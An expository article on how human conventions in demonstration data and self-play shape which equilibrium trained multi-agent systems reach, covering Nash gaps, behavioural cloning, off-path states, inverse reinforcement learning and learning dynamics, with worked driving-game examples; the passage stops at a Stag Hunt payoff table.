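# Human conventions in demonstration data and the equilibria that trained agents reach

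## Conventions and equilibria

A convention is a way of behaving that people follow because they expect others to follow it, and that could have been different. Driving on the right works in France because everyone there does it, and driving on the left works in Japan for the same reason. Philosophers and economists study conventions with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others do. Conventions now matter in machine learning too, because developers train agents (programs that choose actions) for roads, card games and negotiations, where other agents or people are also acting. In many of these settings, several ways of behaving could work, and the one an agent adopts depends partly on whether it learns from recordings of people, from practice with copies of itself, or from both.

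### A game for two drivers

Two cars approach each other on a narrow, unmarked road. Each driver keeps left or right, and both choose at the same time. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise each gets 0.

| | Oncoming driver keeps left | Oncoming driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

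A game in this sense consists of the agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Here the agents have nothing to observe, so a policy is a single number, the probability of keeping left. In a driving simulator, a policy has to repeatedly turn positions, speeds and lane lines into steering and braking, but the definitions below still apply.

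A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by departing alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the check in machine learning terms. All policies but one are frozen, and the check is whether a further improvement step would change the remaining policy. At an equilibrium it would not, whichever agent's policy is free to change. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium because a driver who switches alone drops from a payoff of 1 to 0, and both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason.

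There is also a third equilibrium, in which each driver chooses a side by tossing a fair coin. If the oncoming driver keeps left with probability p, the average payoff is p for keeping left and 1 − p for keeping right. These are equal when p is 1/2, so neither driver can do better by changing. This equilibrium is poor because the drivers fail to pass half the time and average 1/2 each. The Nash gap is the most that any agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. It is zero at all three equilibria and 1 when one driver keeps left and the other keeps right.

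In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy toward whatever earned more. In self-play, the agent trains with or against copies of itself. Two copies in the driving game earn nothing until they happen to choose the same side, and training then reinforces that choice. One run can end with both keeping left and the next with both keeping right, and either outcome earns a perfect score.

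Behavioural cloning trains a policy, without using a reward, to reproduce the action a person took in each recorded situation. It learns from demonstrations, which are recorded observations and actions of people acting together. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe it as the standard way to model human behaviour from data. For example, a policy cloned from French driving logs drives on the right because the recorded drivers did, although its training did not cover why driving on the right is useful.

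### What counts as a convention

Most later work starts from David Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969), which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still calls arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation, subject to several conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full. Everyone conforms to the regularity, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Everyone also prefers that everyone conform, on condition that at least all but one do. There must be an alternative regularity, impossible to follow at the same time, to which everyone would likewise prefer universal conformity if at least all but one conformed to it. All these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning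 that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Conventions are arbitrary because Lewis's definition requires each one to have an alternative. Everybody eats and sleeps, but these regularities have no alternative, so they are not conventions. Lewis also requires that people prefer to conform, which makes his notion narrower than equilibrium. If two drivers each toss a coin to choose a side of the road, they are in equilibrium, but neither has any reason to prefer tossing a coin to keeping left, so coin-tossing is not a convention in Lewis's sense.

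Philosophers have since disputed nearly every clause of David Lewis's definition of convention. Tyler Burge objected that an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention, whatever they know about alternatives. Robert Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf dropped the preference for general conformity. Researchers who train agents need even less of the definition, since it is unclear what common knowledge among neural networks would mean. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, keep only the requirements that a convention be an equilibrium and that it be one of several. A group's convention is then the equilibrium it actually follows.

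Lerer and Peysakhovich also define when conventions are incompatible. Two equilibria, π and π′, are incompatible if the agents' policies no longer form an equilibrium when one agent plays its part in π and all the others play theirs in π′. Keeping left and keeping right are incompatible because a left-keeper who meets a right-keeper would gain 1 by switching. *NestRL* (2026) applies the definition to teams of people and machines, where the human may already be following a convention that the machine's training never reached.

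This test gives a yes-or-no answer and does not measure how much payoff a mismatch loses. *ConventionPlay* (2026) offers a graded version, which first scores each policy when it is paired with a copy of itself. Two policies belong to the same convention if their score together is at most a small margin ε below the lower of those two scores. They belong to different conventions if it is at least a larger margin δ below. In the driving game, the shortfall between left and right is 1, the whole payoff. Under this definition, two conventions can have identical self-play scores, so a developer who looks only at those scores cannot detect the clash.

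Conventions are distinct from laws. Most countries specify by law which side of the road to drive on, but Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) note that rules of this kind need not be codified to influence behaviour. If the statute lapsed, drivers would still keep to the usual side to avoid oncoming traffic. A speed limit that nobody observes, by contrast, is a law without a corresponding convention.

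Moral norms also differ from conventions in that they often require people to give something up, as when someone keeps a promise they would be better off breaking. Following a convention is in each person's interest so long as the others follow it. Breaking a convention of etiquette or fashion is not necessarily immoral. A visitor who drives on the right in Britain does wrong only because this endangers people who rely on the local practice.

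A convention also need not be the best arrangement available. Suppose the driving game is changed only so that each driver gets a payoff of 2 when both keep right. Both keeping left is still an equilibrium, and still a convention by Lewis's definition, because a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. An agent that reached the better equilibrium in training would still crash among people who keep left.

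### Where self-play is safe, and where it stops being safe

The best-known successes of self-play are in chess and Go, which are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the players in every such finite game have maximin strategies, which have the best possible worst case. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) restates the result as showing that these strategies are interchangeable and yield a unique payoff.

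A two-player zero-sum game has a value, v, that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can hold the first player to. If A and B are two equilibria of the game, the first player's strategy from A yields at least v against any opponent, and the second player's strategy from B concedes at most v. When these two strategies meet, the result is exactly v and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so they also form an equilibrium. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning algorithm for both chess-like and poker-like games, cites this property as one reason why computing an equilibrium is a sensible goal in two-player zero-sum games.

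By Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition, then, two-player zero-sum games have no incompatible conventions. It does not matter which equilibrium self-play reaches or which one the next opponent prefers. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) reports a direct test that steered training to chosen members of a family of equilibria. Their payoffs against a best-responding opponent differed by about one part in ten thousand. The choice of equilibrium mattered only against fixed opponents who were not playing an equilibrium themselves.

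All this assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which simple self-play often does not do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, notes that convergence is provable for zero-sum games with perfect information, where both players see everything, but that strategies may oscillate in other games. Garrido-Merchán adds that in some zero-sum games the average of the policies over training converges to the equilibrium while the latest policy moves away from it. In one worked example, the latest policy's divergence from the equilibrium grew from 0.036 to 1.202 over two thousand steps, while the score stayed at zero.

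When players' interests coincide, even in part, the guarantee no longer holds. In the driving game, keeping left guarantees a driver only 0, because the other driver may keep right. Flipping a fair coin gives the best guarantee, an average of 1/2 whatever the other driver does. A newcomer who knows the local convention gets 1, so knowing it adds 1/2 to the guaranteed payoff. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use the same payoff table to show that two players can each learn an optimal strategy in self-play and still get 0 when they play each other.

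When players' interests only partly coincide, they also disagree over which equilibrium to use. Garrido-Merchán gives the classic example of two people who want to spend the evening together, one preferring the opera and the other football. Going to the opera together gives the opera lover a payoff of 2 and the football fan 1, football reverses the payoffs, and an evening apart gives both 0. Both shared outings are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both people randomize their choices, miss each other five times in nine and average 2/3 each. A developer who reports that training "converged to an equilibrium" could be describing any of the three.

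With more than two players, equilibria may not be interchangeable even when payoffs sum to zero. Suppose three players each name left or right, and anyone who is alone in their choice loses 2 while the others gain 1 each. Everyone naming left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone naming right, but an agent from a left-naming group placed with two right-namers loses 2 a round. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested several forms of self-play on two small symmetric zero-sum games for more than two players. Where there were several equilibria, self-play could reach different ones depending on its starting point, and none of the forms tested reliably secured an equal share.

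Other players can also hurt an agent by changing their strategies together. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, two players attack each other while a third relaxes. This is an equilibrium because an attacker that switched to the third player alone would lose to its rival whatever it gained. If both attackers switch at once, the third player loses twice the stake.

Self-play can still succeed without such a guarantee, and programs based on it have beaten professionals at poker with several players. MacQueen and Wright argue that this is because self-play settles into a part of the game that behaves almost like a collection of two-player contests, and they support this explanation with experiments on a miniature poker game. Self-play has been less successful in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's support. Bakhtin and colleagues report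 that DORA, an earlier program trained by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version of Diplomacy. In the full game, it played well with copies of itself but poorly with anyone else.

### Three failures that look alike from outside

When a trained agent does badly among people, it may be following a different equilibrium of the game they are playing. It may also have reached an equilibrium of a different game, because the reward omits something people care about, or it may have failed to learn. A slightly extended driving game shows how to tell these explanations apart. In this version, each driver also chooses between driving forwards and driving in reverse. The training reward ignores that choice, but people dislike reversing, which lowers their payoff by, say, 0.2.

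Two agents that both drive forwards on the left have reached another equilibrium of the same game. Their Nash gap is zero under the training reward and stays zero when the penalty for reversing is added, but their convention is wrong for a country where people keep right. Two agents that keep right in reverse also have a gap of zero under the training reward, but under the full payoffs each would gain 0.2 by turning the car round. Two agents that still collide have a gap of 1 even under the training reward.

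Agents in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic simulation got stuck never moving, which the researchers fixed by raising the collision penalty gradually over the first half of training. The stuck agents had failed to learn rather than settled on a very cautious convention, since any one of them could have collected reward by driving to its goal.

Better training helps agents that have not learned, and a corrected reward helps agents that reverse. Neither helps the left-keepers, whose training lacked only information about which side people drive on. A designer can write that information into the reward as a penalty for keeping left, but this amounts to what Garrido-Merchán describes as replacing the game with another. A small penalty also may not be enough. With a penalty of c, two left-keepers get 1 − c each and a driver who switches alone gets 0, so both keeping left remains an equilibrium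 unless c exceeds 1.

Authors do not always keep these cases separate. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that an agent trained only to reach a destination safely may drive there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. They attribute the mismatch between self-play agents and people to an underspecified reward. That explains reversing better than it explains driving on the wrong side, since drivers choose a side only to arrive safely, which the reward already covers. Their results also raise the possibility of learning failure. When every car ran the same policy, policies trained by self-play alone collided in 1.0% of test scenarios, compared with 0.2% for policies also trained on 30 minutes of human driving. Copies of one policy cannot have conflicting conventions, so the human data seem to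 have improved the learning itself, which may also explain some of the benefit seen in other tests.

### The argument and its weakest premise

Bakhtin and colleagues state the case against relying on self-play in its strongest form: in games that involve cooperation, self-play guarantees nothing about performance with people, even with unlimited computing power. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. In a given setting, people follow one equilibrium.
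2. The setting has other equilibria, incompatible with theirs.
3. The training objective does not single out the one people follow.
4. Training may therefore end at an equilibrium that people do not follow.
5. An agent that follows it does harm when it meets people.

It is easy to show that other equilibria exist. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's communication game, a speaker has 20 symbols with which to name three landmarks, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes. In their traffic game, agents from separate training runs settled on different sides of the road. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that an agent that invented its own means of communication in self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

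Whether the objective favours the human equilibrium depends on where cars start and where they are going, as well as on the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues start every training scenario from recorded traffic, giving cars the positions and destinations of real vehicles. If a car begins in the right-hand lane and its goal is further along that lane, the scenario already provides a good deal of information about which side to use, before any human action enters the car's training.

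That may explain why the harm they measured is modest. They placed trained agents among cars that repeated recorded human paths. Agents trained without human demonstrations caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios, against 0.6% to 0.7% for agents trained with 30 minutes to 3 hours of demonstrations. This threefold difference matters on a road, but one would expect far more collisions from a car driving on the wrong side. The agents therefore probably differ from human drivers in subtler ways, in the gaps between cars and in who waits for whom. Whether another equilibrium causes harm, and how much, thus has to be measured in each setting, with something like *ConventionPlay*'s δ.

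Lerer and Peysakhovich's key assumption, as they identify it, is that the group an agent joins already has stable conventions and plays some equilibrium. This is the premise most open to doubt. It holds almost exactly for which side of the road people drive on. But when drivers merge or decide who goes first at a narrow gap, they differ from one another and make mistakes, and it is not obvious that they follow any equilibrium, let alone the same one. Philosophers raised a similar objection to Lewis's account of convention, which requires near-complete conformity and so excludes customs that many people neglect. Some of them now treat conventionality as a matter of degree.

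In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards but their own and may give only limited hints. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, analysed 425 games by 155 people on a public website. For every card played, they computed how likely the play was to fail given only what the hints literally established. Plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than this predicted, which they attribute to conventions that give hints an extra meaning. A second, separately collected set of games showed almost the same pattern across situations (correlation 0.97), so these players seem to share a convention. But both sets come from one community that publishes its system and teaches it to newcomers, and Fukushima and Puphal caution that their estimate describes taught play, not typical human play. Someone who learned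 Hanabi from the rulebook may follow a different convention or none at all.

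## What a record of human play determines

Suppose all the drivers in a city follow one convention and a developer has unlimited recordings of them. Behavioural cloning can then learn every recorded choice exactly. But the recordings do not show what these drivers would do in situations that their convention prevents, which a newcomer or a mistake can still cause.

### A junction where everyone yields

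A car on a main road and a car on a side road reach a junction at the same moment. By convention, the side-road car waits, and it does so in every log. The main-road driver gets a payoff of 2 for passing first, and the side-road driver gets 1 for passing second. If the side-road car pulls out instead, the main-road driver can brake, which swaps the payoffs, or keep going, which causes a collision and gives both drivers −10. The table lists the main-road driver's payoff first.

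| Main-road driver's policy | Side-road car waits (every log) | Side-road car pulls out (no log) |
|---|---|---|
| **Brake if a car pulls out** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Keep going regardless** | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |

A car pulling out is an off-path situation, meaning one that does not arise while everyone follows the convention. Both policies in the table match the logs perfectly, and we could not tell them apart by collecting more logs of the same kind. The simplest cloning method counts how often drivers took each action in each situation. Where it has no counts, it gives every action equal probability, so the clone would hit half of the cars that pulled out. A neural network extrapolates from similar situations. It may brake, as recorded drivers did for a car stopped in their lane, or drive on, as they did when a car was waiting at the line.

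The Nash gap also depends on the behaviour missing from the record. If the main-road car would brake, the side-road car gains 1 by pulling out, so the gap is 1. If the main-road car would keep going, pulling out lowers the side-road car's payoff by 11, so the gap is 0. The policies that form an equilibrium are therefore the ones that crash when the side-road driver pulls out by mistake, so a small Nash gap doesn't show that the other drivers would cope if somebody broke the convention.

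Assuming that the recorded drivers are in equilibrium narrows the possibilities a little. If main-road drivers keep going with probability q, pulling out earns the side-road driver 2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q on average. That is no better than waiting if q is at least 1/12. A developer who knew the payoffs could conclude that main-road drivers would keep going at least one time in twelve, but could not tell whether they would always do so. If fines also deter side-road drivers from pulling out, even that conclusion no longer follows.

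### What matching the record guarantees

Tang, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, distinguish doing as well as the experts from being as hard to exploit. They study a mediator, such as a route-planning app, that privately recommends an action to each agent and learns its recommendations from those of an expert. Let J_i(σ) be agent i's expected total payoff when everyone follows the recommendations σ, and J_i(σ, φ) its payoff when it alone departs from them by some rule φ. The expert's recommendations are σ_E. Then:

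- value gap = the maximum over agents i of J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)
- regret R(σ) = the maximum over agents i and rules φ of J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)
- regret gap = R(σ) − R(σ_E)

When agents choose their actions independently, regret equals the Nash gap. A mediator can instead link its recommendations to different agents, as a traffic light does when it shows green to one road and red to the other. Linked recommendations with zero regret form a correlated equilibrium, a broader notion than Nash equilibrium.

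Methods built for a single agent control the value gap well. Suppose that cloning makes an average error of ε per step on the states (situations) that the expert visits, in a game of H steps. The value gap is then at most of order εH², because one early error can lead to unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps. With perfect matching it is zero. To see why the regret gap behaves differently, Tang and colleagues split an agent's gain from departing into three parts:

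J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) = [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ)] + [J_i(σ_E, φ) − J_i(σ_E)] + [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)]

The last bracket is the value gap for agent i. The middle bracket is what the agent could have gained by departing from the expert's recommendations, which is at most zero if the expert is at an equilibrium. The first bracket compares the learner with the expert after the agent has departed, and a record in which everyone follows the recommendations contains no data on play after a departure.

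Tang and colleagues prove that this bracket can be large by constructing a game in which the learner visits every state, and takes every joint action there, exactly as often as the expert does. The regret gap still grows in proportion to H, because one agent can steer the game into a state that the expert never visits. In the junction, which is a one-step version, a clone that brakes has a value gap of 0 and a regret gap of 1 if the recorded main-road drivers would keep going.

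The same split appears in games with populations so large that each agent responds only to the crowd as a whole. According to *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026), an agent in such a game may earn high rewards while remaining far from a Nash equilibrium. The paper's bound on a clone's exploitability contains the factor (1 + L_P + L_E)^H, where H is the number of steps in the game, and L_P and L_E measure how sharply the environment and the expert respond to changes in the crowd. If L_P and L_E sum to 0.1 and the game lasts 100 steps, the factor is about 14,000. This is a worst-case bound, and the bound for a method that also matches how the crowd evolves grows only with H².

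### How much data off-path situations require

Real logs contain some rule-breaking, so a developer may hope that enough of them will cover the gaps. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how many are enough. They assume a two-player zero-sum game and experts who play a Nash equilibrium. Such games have no incompatible conventions, so any difficulty that remains comes from off-path situations alone. For policies cloned from N recorded games, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ:

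Nash gap ≤ C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(S A log²(2S/δ) / N)

S is the number of states, and A is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. A payoff t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as one now, so the effective length of the game is 1/(1 − γ). C is the concentrability coefficient. It is based on games in which an opponent works out the best response to one player's clone and then uses it against the original expert. Each state's ratio is its frequency in those games divided by its frequency in the record. C is the largest ratio for one player plus the largest for the other.

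If a state appears in one recorded game in 1,000 and an exploiting opponent would always enter it, C is about 1,000. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of N, matching the guarantee for C near 1 takes about a million times as many records. If the state never appears, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. No other method of learning from a fixed record does better in general. For any such method, Freihaut and colleagues construct a game in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ) however large the record is, even if the learner knows how every action changes the state.

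*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, uses a game with only three states. Player 2 chooses between a state in which nobody scores and one in which the two play a version of matching pennies, a guessing game that requires both to randomize. The guessing game is worth 1 on average to player 1, so at equilibrium player 2 never enters it, and the record contains no information about how player 1 should randomize there. A clone of player 1 trained on that record has to guess, and if it guesses badly, player 2 can win by entering, which would lose against the real expert.

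The proof uses two such games that differ only in the payoffs of the guessing game. If nobody enters the guessing game, expert play looks the same in both, yet player 1 needs a different mixture in each, so no learner can get both right from the record. In a game of H steps, the Nash gap can therefore be at least (H − 1)/60 even with unlimited data. This means the relevant coefficient, C_max, has to account for states that opponents would enter only to exploit a clone that has no data on them. If the guessing game does occasionally appear in the record, any algorithm needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² records to reach a gap of ε in the hardest cases, and cloning needs at most on the order of C_max²/ε². Better algorithms could thus reduce the dependence on C_max but not on ε.

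A learner that can query the experts avoids the problem. It reaches unfamiliar states by playing and queries what the expert would do there. Tang and colleagues had proposed such an algorithm, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of states. MURMAIL, the first practical replacement by Freihaut and colleagues, needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ queries to reach a gap of ε, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many. MAIL-WARM, from the follow-up, first explores without any reward to learn how to reach each state. It needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, so halving the gap takes four times as many, but the number still grows with the cube of the number of states. For drivers, a query would mean putting people in a simulator and having another car pull out in front of them. The guarantee also assumes that the experts' answers belong to the same equilibrium as the recorded play.

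These results treat every state as unrelated to every other. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner describe states by features, and shows that a coefficient computed from those features can be small even where C_max is infinite. A clone that represents both a parked van and a car pulling out as "obstacle ahead" can apply what it learned about the van to the car. The features must also be detailed enough to express the experts' policy. If they make all states look alike, the coefficient takes its smallest possible value, 1, but the clone cannot tell when to brake. In Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4, a neural-network version of the method that also queries the expert clearly outperformed cloning.

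### When exact matching is enough

The theory so far mostly concerns two players with opposed interests, whereas conventions matter most when interests overlap. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) covers games with any number of players and any payoffs, again with experts who play a Nash equilibrium. If the experts visit every state, a learner that exactly matches their state and action frequencies recovers their equilibrium. If they leave some states unvisited, the same exact match can leave a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ), as large as the total payoff at stake.

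Matching only how often the experts visit each state is not enough either, even when they visit every state. In one three-state cooperative game, expert play earns an average of 2/3 per step, but a different policy that visits each state just as often loses 1 per step.

For learners that match only approximately, Bergerault and colleagues derive a bound for n agents:

Nash gap ≤ (2nε + δ(ε)) / (1 − γ)²

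Here ε is the cloning error, and δ(ε) is the most that any agent's best response can shift when the others err by ε. If every expert's strategy is best whatever the others do, δ is zero and accurate cloning is enough, but agents in that situation have little need for a convention.

Conventions can still pass this test. In a game where two players choose a side of the road, clones that each keep left 95% of the time have a Nash gap of only 0.045, because left remains the best response for both. In longer games, a small error can have a much larger effect. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which an error in a rarely visited state, too small to show in the average error, reverses a player's best response everywhere. They also prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium from scratch, even when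 the game is fully known.

### Why recovering the reward does not settle it

A developer could try to learn what drivers want instead of copying what they do. With inverse reinforcement learning, the developer searches for a reward under which recorded behaviour is optimal. With inverse game theory, which covers several agents, the developer searches for payoffs under which their recorded strategies form an equilibrium. An agent with an estimate of how much drivers dislike collisions could work out that it should brake when a car pulls out, even if no log contains the event.

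Many payoffs fit the same record. If every recorded driver keeps right, each may be getting 1 for choosing the same side as the oncoming driver, 1 for keeping right whatever the other driver does, or 0 in every case. An agent trained on the second payoff would keep right even in Britain. The first payoff is the true one, but it supports keeping left equally well, so self-play under it may end with everyone keeping left. Recovering the reward therefore discards the one thing the record established, which is the side people use.

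*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) gives a similar example with two hunters who each choose stag or hare. If an observer sees both choose stag, the only constraint on the payoffs is that neither hunter would have gained by switching alone. One set of payoffs that meets this constraint makes stag each hunter's best choice whatever the other does. Another adds two equilibria in which one hunter chooses stag and the other hare, so the hunters have to coordinate on making different choices.

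This ambiguity has shaped the field's methods. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) named multiple equilibria as one reason why most imitation methods of the time did not apply to several agents. The paper's method, MAGAIL, alternates between training classifiers to tell recorded states and actions from generated ones and training the agents' policies to produce behaviour that the classifiers cannot distinguish from the record. Song and colleagues prove that the ideal result perfectly matches the experts' frequencies of states and actions. Tang and colleagues later showed that such a match can still leave a large regret gap.

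A successor, *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), recovers rewards as well as policies, and its policies earned more than MAGAIL's in every environment tested. But Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method requires a game with a unique equilibrium, which rules out even choosing which side of the road to drive on. They drop the requirement by inferring each agent's reward separately while holding the other agents to their recorded behaviour. The record is then an equilibrium of the inferred rewards. But rewards learned this way tended to produce undesirable behaviour when the agent met players other than those in the record, except in settings such as certain auctions, where the data identify the payoffs.

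Freihaut and Ramponi propose to make the equilibrium unique by giving agents a bonus proportional to the entropy (unpredictability) of their choices. In the game of choosing a side, a bonus with a weight of 0.2 leaves both conventions in place in slightly noisy form, with drivers on the usual side 99.3% of the time. The equilibrium becomes unique only at a weight of 1/2 or more, and it is then the coin toss, so neither convention survives. A small bonus is still useful because it makes every action occasionally appear in the record, which reduces the number of unvisited states.

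### Whether people follow one equilibrium

All the guarantees above assume that the recorded people play an equilibrium. *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021) tests this assumption with a computer game. Two cars start at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and either can pull into a lay-by to let the other pass. Players lose 1 point per step, gain 30 for arriving and lose 100 for colliding. Shapira and Azaria identify two mirrored equilibria, in which one car drives straight on and the other makes way. Most of the 446 people who completed the experiment followed neither role.

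Shapira and Azaria also estimated a model of human play from the data and computed the best policy against it. The model predicted an average score of 14.5 for this policy, but it scored −5.3 with real people. A policy that gave 87% of the weight to the human's score and 13% to its own scored 15.9. Each participant played only once, against a program, so no convention had time to form, and experienced drivers on a familiar lane may well do better. The result is therefore stronger evidence against assuming equilibrium play in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, and developers have the least data on unfamiliar situations.

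A dataset can also fail the assumption when every person in it follows a convention. Unlike the Hanabi games, which come from one community, driving logs may pool cities, driving styles and plain errors. Suppose that 70% of recorded encounters come from a place where everyone keeps right and 30% from a place where everyone keeps left, and that the clone's input does not include the place. No two recorded drivers ever clash. A clone learns to keep right with probability 0.7, and two clones that choose independently produce the following:

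| | In the record | Two independent clones |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep right** | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| **Both keep left** | 30% | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| **Mismatch** | 0% | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% |

Each clone reproduces an individual driver's frequencies exactly, but the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.58. More data of the same kind leaves the mismatch rate at 42%. The recorded drivers knew which country they were in, but the clones' input omits it, so adding the country would remove the mismatch. Differences in style are harder to fix this way, because logs rarely label whatever two drivers used to settle who went first.

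Pooling does not cause this damage in two-player zero-sum games, where a mixture of equilibria is also an equilibrium. It can even help, because data from several equilibria cover more states and so reduce the concentrability coefficient, as Freihaut and colleagues note. A developer who tested a cloning method only on these games would miss the problem.

### Learning joint behaviour

The clones in the table fail because each learns the distribution of its own actions but not how they correlate with the other car's. One remedy is to learn the joint distribution and draw both cars' actions from it together, which reproduces the 70% and 30% without any mismatch. This works in a traffic simulator that controls every car, but a single car on the road cannot choose the oncoming driver's action.

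Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, tried to preserve the link between agents' actions while letting each agent act alone. Independent cloning treats the joint policy as a product, π(a₁, a₂ | s) = π(a₁ | s) π(a₂ | s), where s is the state and a₁ and a₂ are the two agents' actions. Their method, CoDAIL, uses π(a₁, a₂ | s) = π(a₁ | s, a₂) π(a₂ | s), so one agent's choice depends on the other's action. Since the agent cannot see a simultaneous action, it uses a learned model of the other agent to predict that action and responds to the prediction. In several simulated tasks, CoDAIL reproduced the demonstrated interactions more closely than earlier methods did.

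Prediction alone does not solve the 70/30 case, however. Each car would predict "right" 70% of the time and choose the side it predicted. Because the two predictions are independent, the cars would still mismatch 42% of the time. To do better, an agent needs to see some sign of what its partner is doing and have enough time to respond.

*MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this works. Two simulated agents had to swap places around a central obstacle. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of six patterns, in which the agents either passed on opposite sides of the obstacle or used the same side with one giving way. Agents trained by conventional cloning with a simple network averaged the patterns and drove into the obstacle in 98 of 100 runs. Agents using diffusion models, which generate a plan by gradually removing noise from a random one, kept the patterns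 distinct and rarely hit the obstacle. The diffusion agents collided with each other in 52 runs when they could not observe each other, and in 12 when they could and revised their plans as they moved.

The improvement more likely came from the agents' ability to see each other than from joint training, which is the cause Dong and colleagues give. Both diffusion versions trained on the sum of the two agents' errors, but each agent has its own network, so adding the errors does not change what either network learns. In a hardware test, two robot arms carrying a basket sometimes started in opposite directions around an obstacle, then revised their plans and settled on the same side. They completed 19 of 20 trials. Both arms had learned from the same 16 demonstrations, however, so neither had to adjust to a partner with different habits. Dong and colleagues also warn that in highly symmetric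 settings, agents can still choose incompatible options and then collide or stall.

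## How learning picks an equilibrium

Several equilibria can fit the reward equally well, and human demonstrations may leave part of the behaviour unspecified. Where training ends then depends on the agents' initial policies and their update rule.

### Starting points and basins of attraction

In the simplest update rule, best-response dynamics, the agents take turns, and each replaces its policy with the one that earns most against the other's current policy. The process stops when neither agent can earn more by switching, so the stopping point is a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that equilibrium.

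In the two-driver game, the best response is to keep left if the other driver does so more than half the time, and to keep right if the other driver does so less than half the time. If both drivers start above one half, they end up on the left, and if both start below, they end up on the right. When they start on opposite sides of one half, the details of the update rule matter. Suppose driver 1 begins by keeping left 90% of the time and driver 2 only 20% of the time:

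| How the drivers update | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 2 responds first | Driver 2 switches to left, then driver 1 settles on left | Both keep left |
| Driver 1 responds first | Driver 1 switches to right, then driver 2 settles on right | Both keep right |
| Both respond at once | Driver 1 goes right and driver 2 goes left, then they swap, and so on | They never agree |
| Both take small steps toward a higher payoff | Driver 2 moves left faster than driver 1 moves right | Both keep left |

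The last row is closest to how neural networks learn. If the drivers keep left with probabilities p and q, driver 1's payoff changes at a rate of 2q − 1 as p rises, and driver 2's at a rate of 2p − 1 as q rises. Here the rates are −0.6 and 0.8, so driver 2 has the stronger incentive to move. In general, both drivers end up on the left if p + q is above 1 and on the right if below 1. Each convention's basin therefore covers half of the starting points, and the random numbers that initialize the networks determine which convention a training run reaches.

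A basin thus depends on both the game and the learning rule. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) examines this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. The basin of one equilibrium in that game covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points. Updating gradually instead of all at once can enlarge this basin if the agents give enough weight to future rewards and seldom try actions at random.

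### The Stag Hunt

In the driving game neither convention is better or easier to learn. The Stag Hunt separates these two properties. Each of two players either hunts a stag, which takes both of them, or forages for a smaller but certain reward:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5, 5 | 0, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

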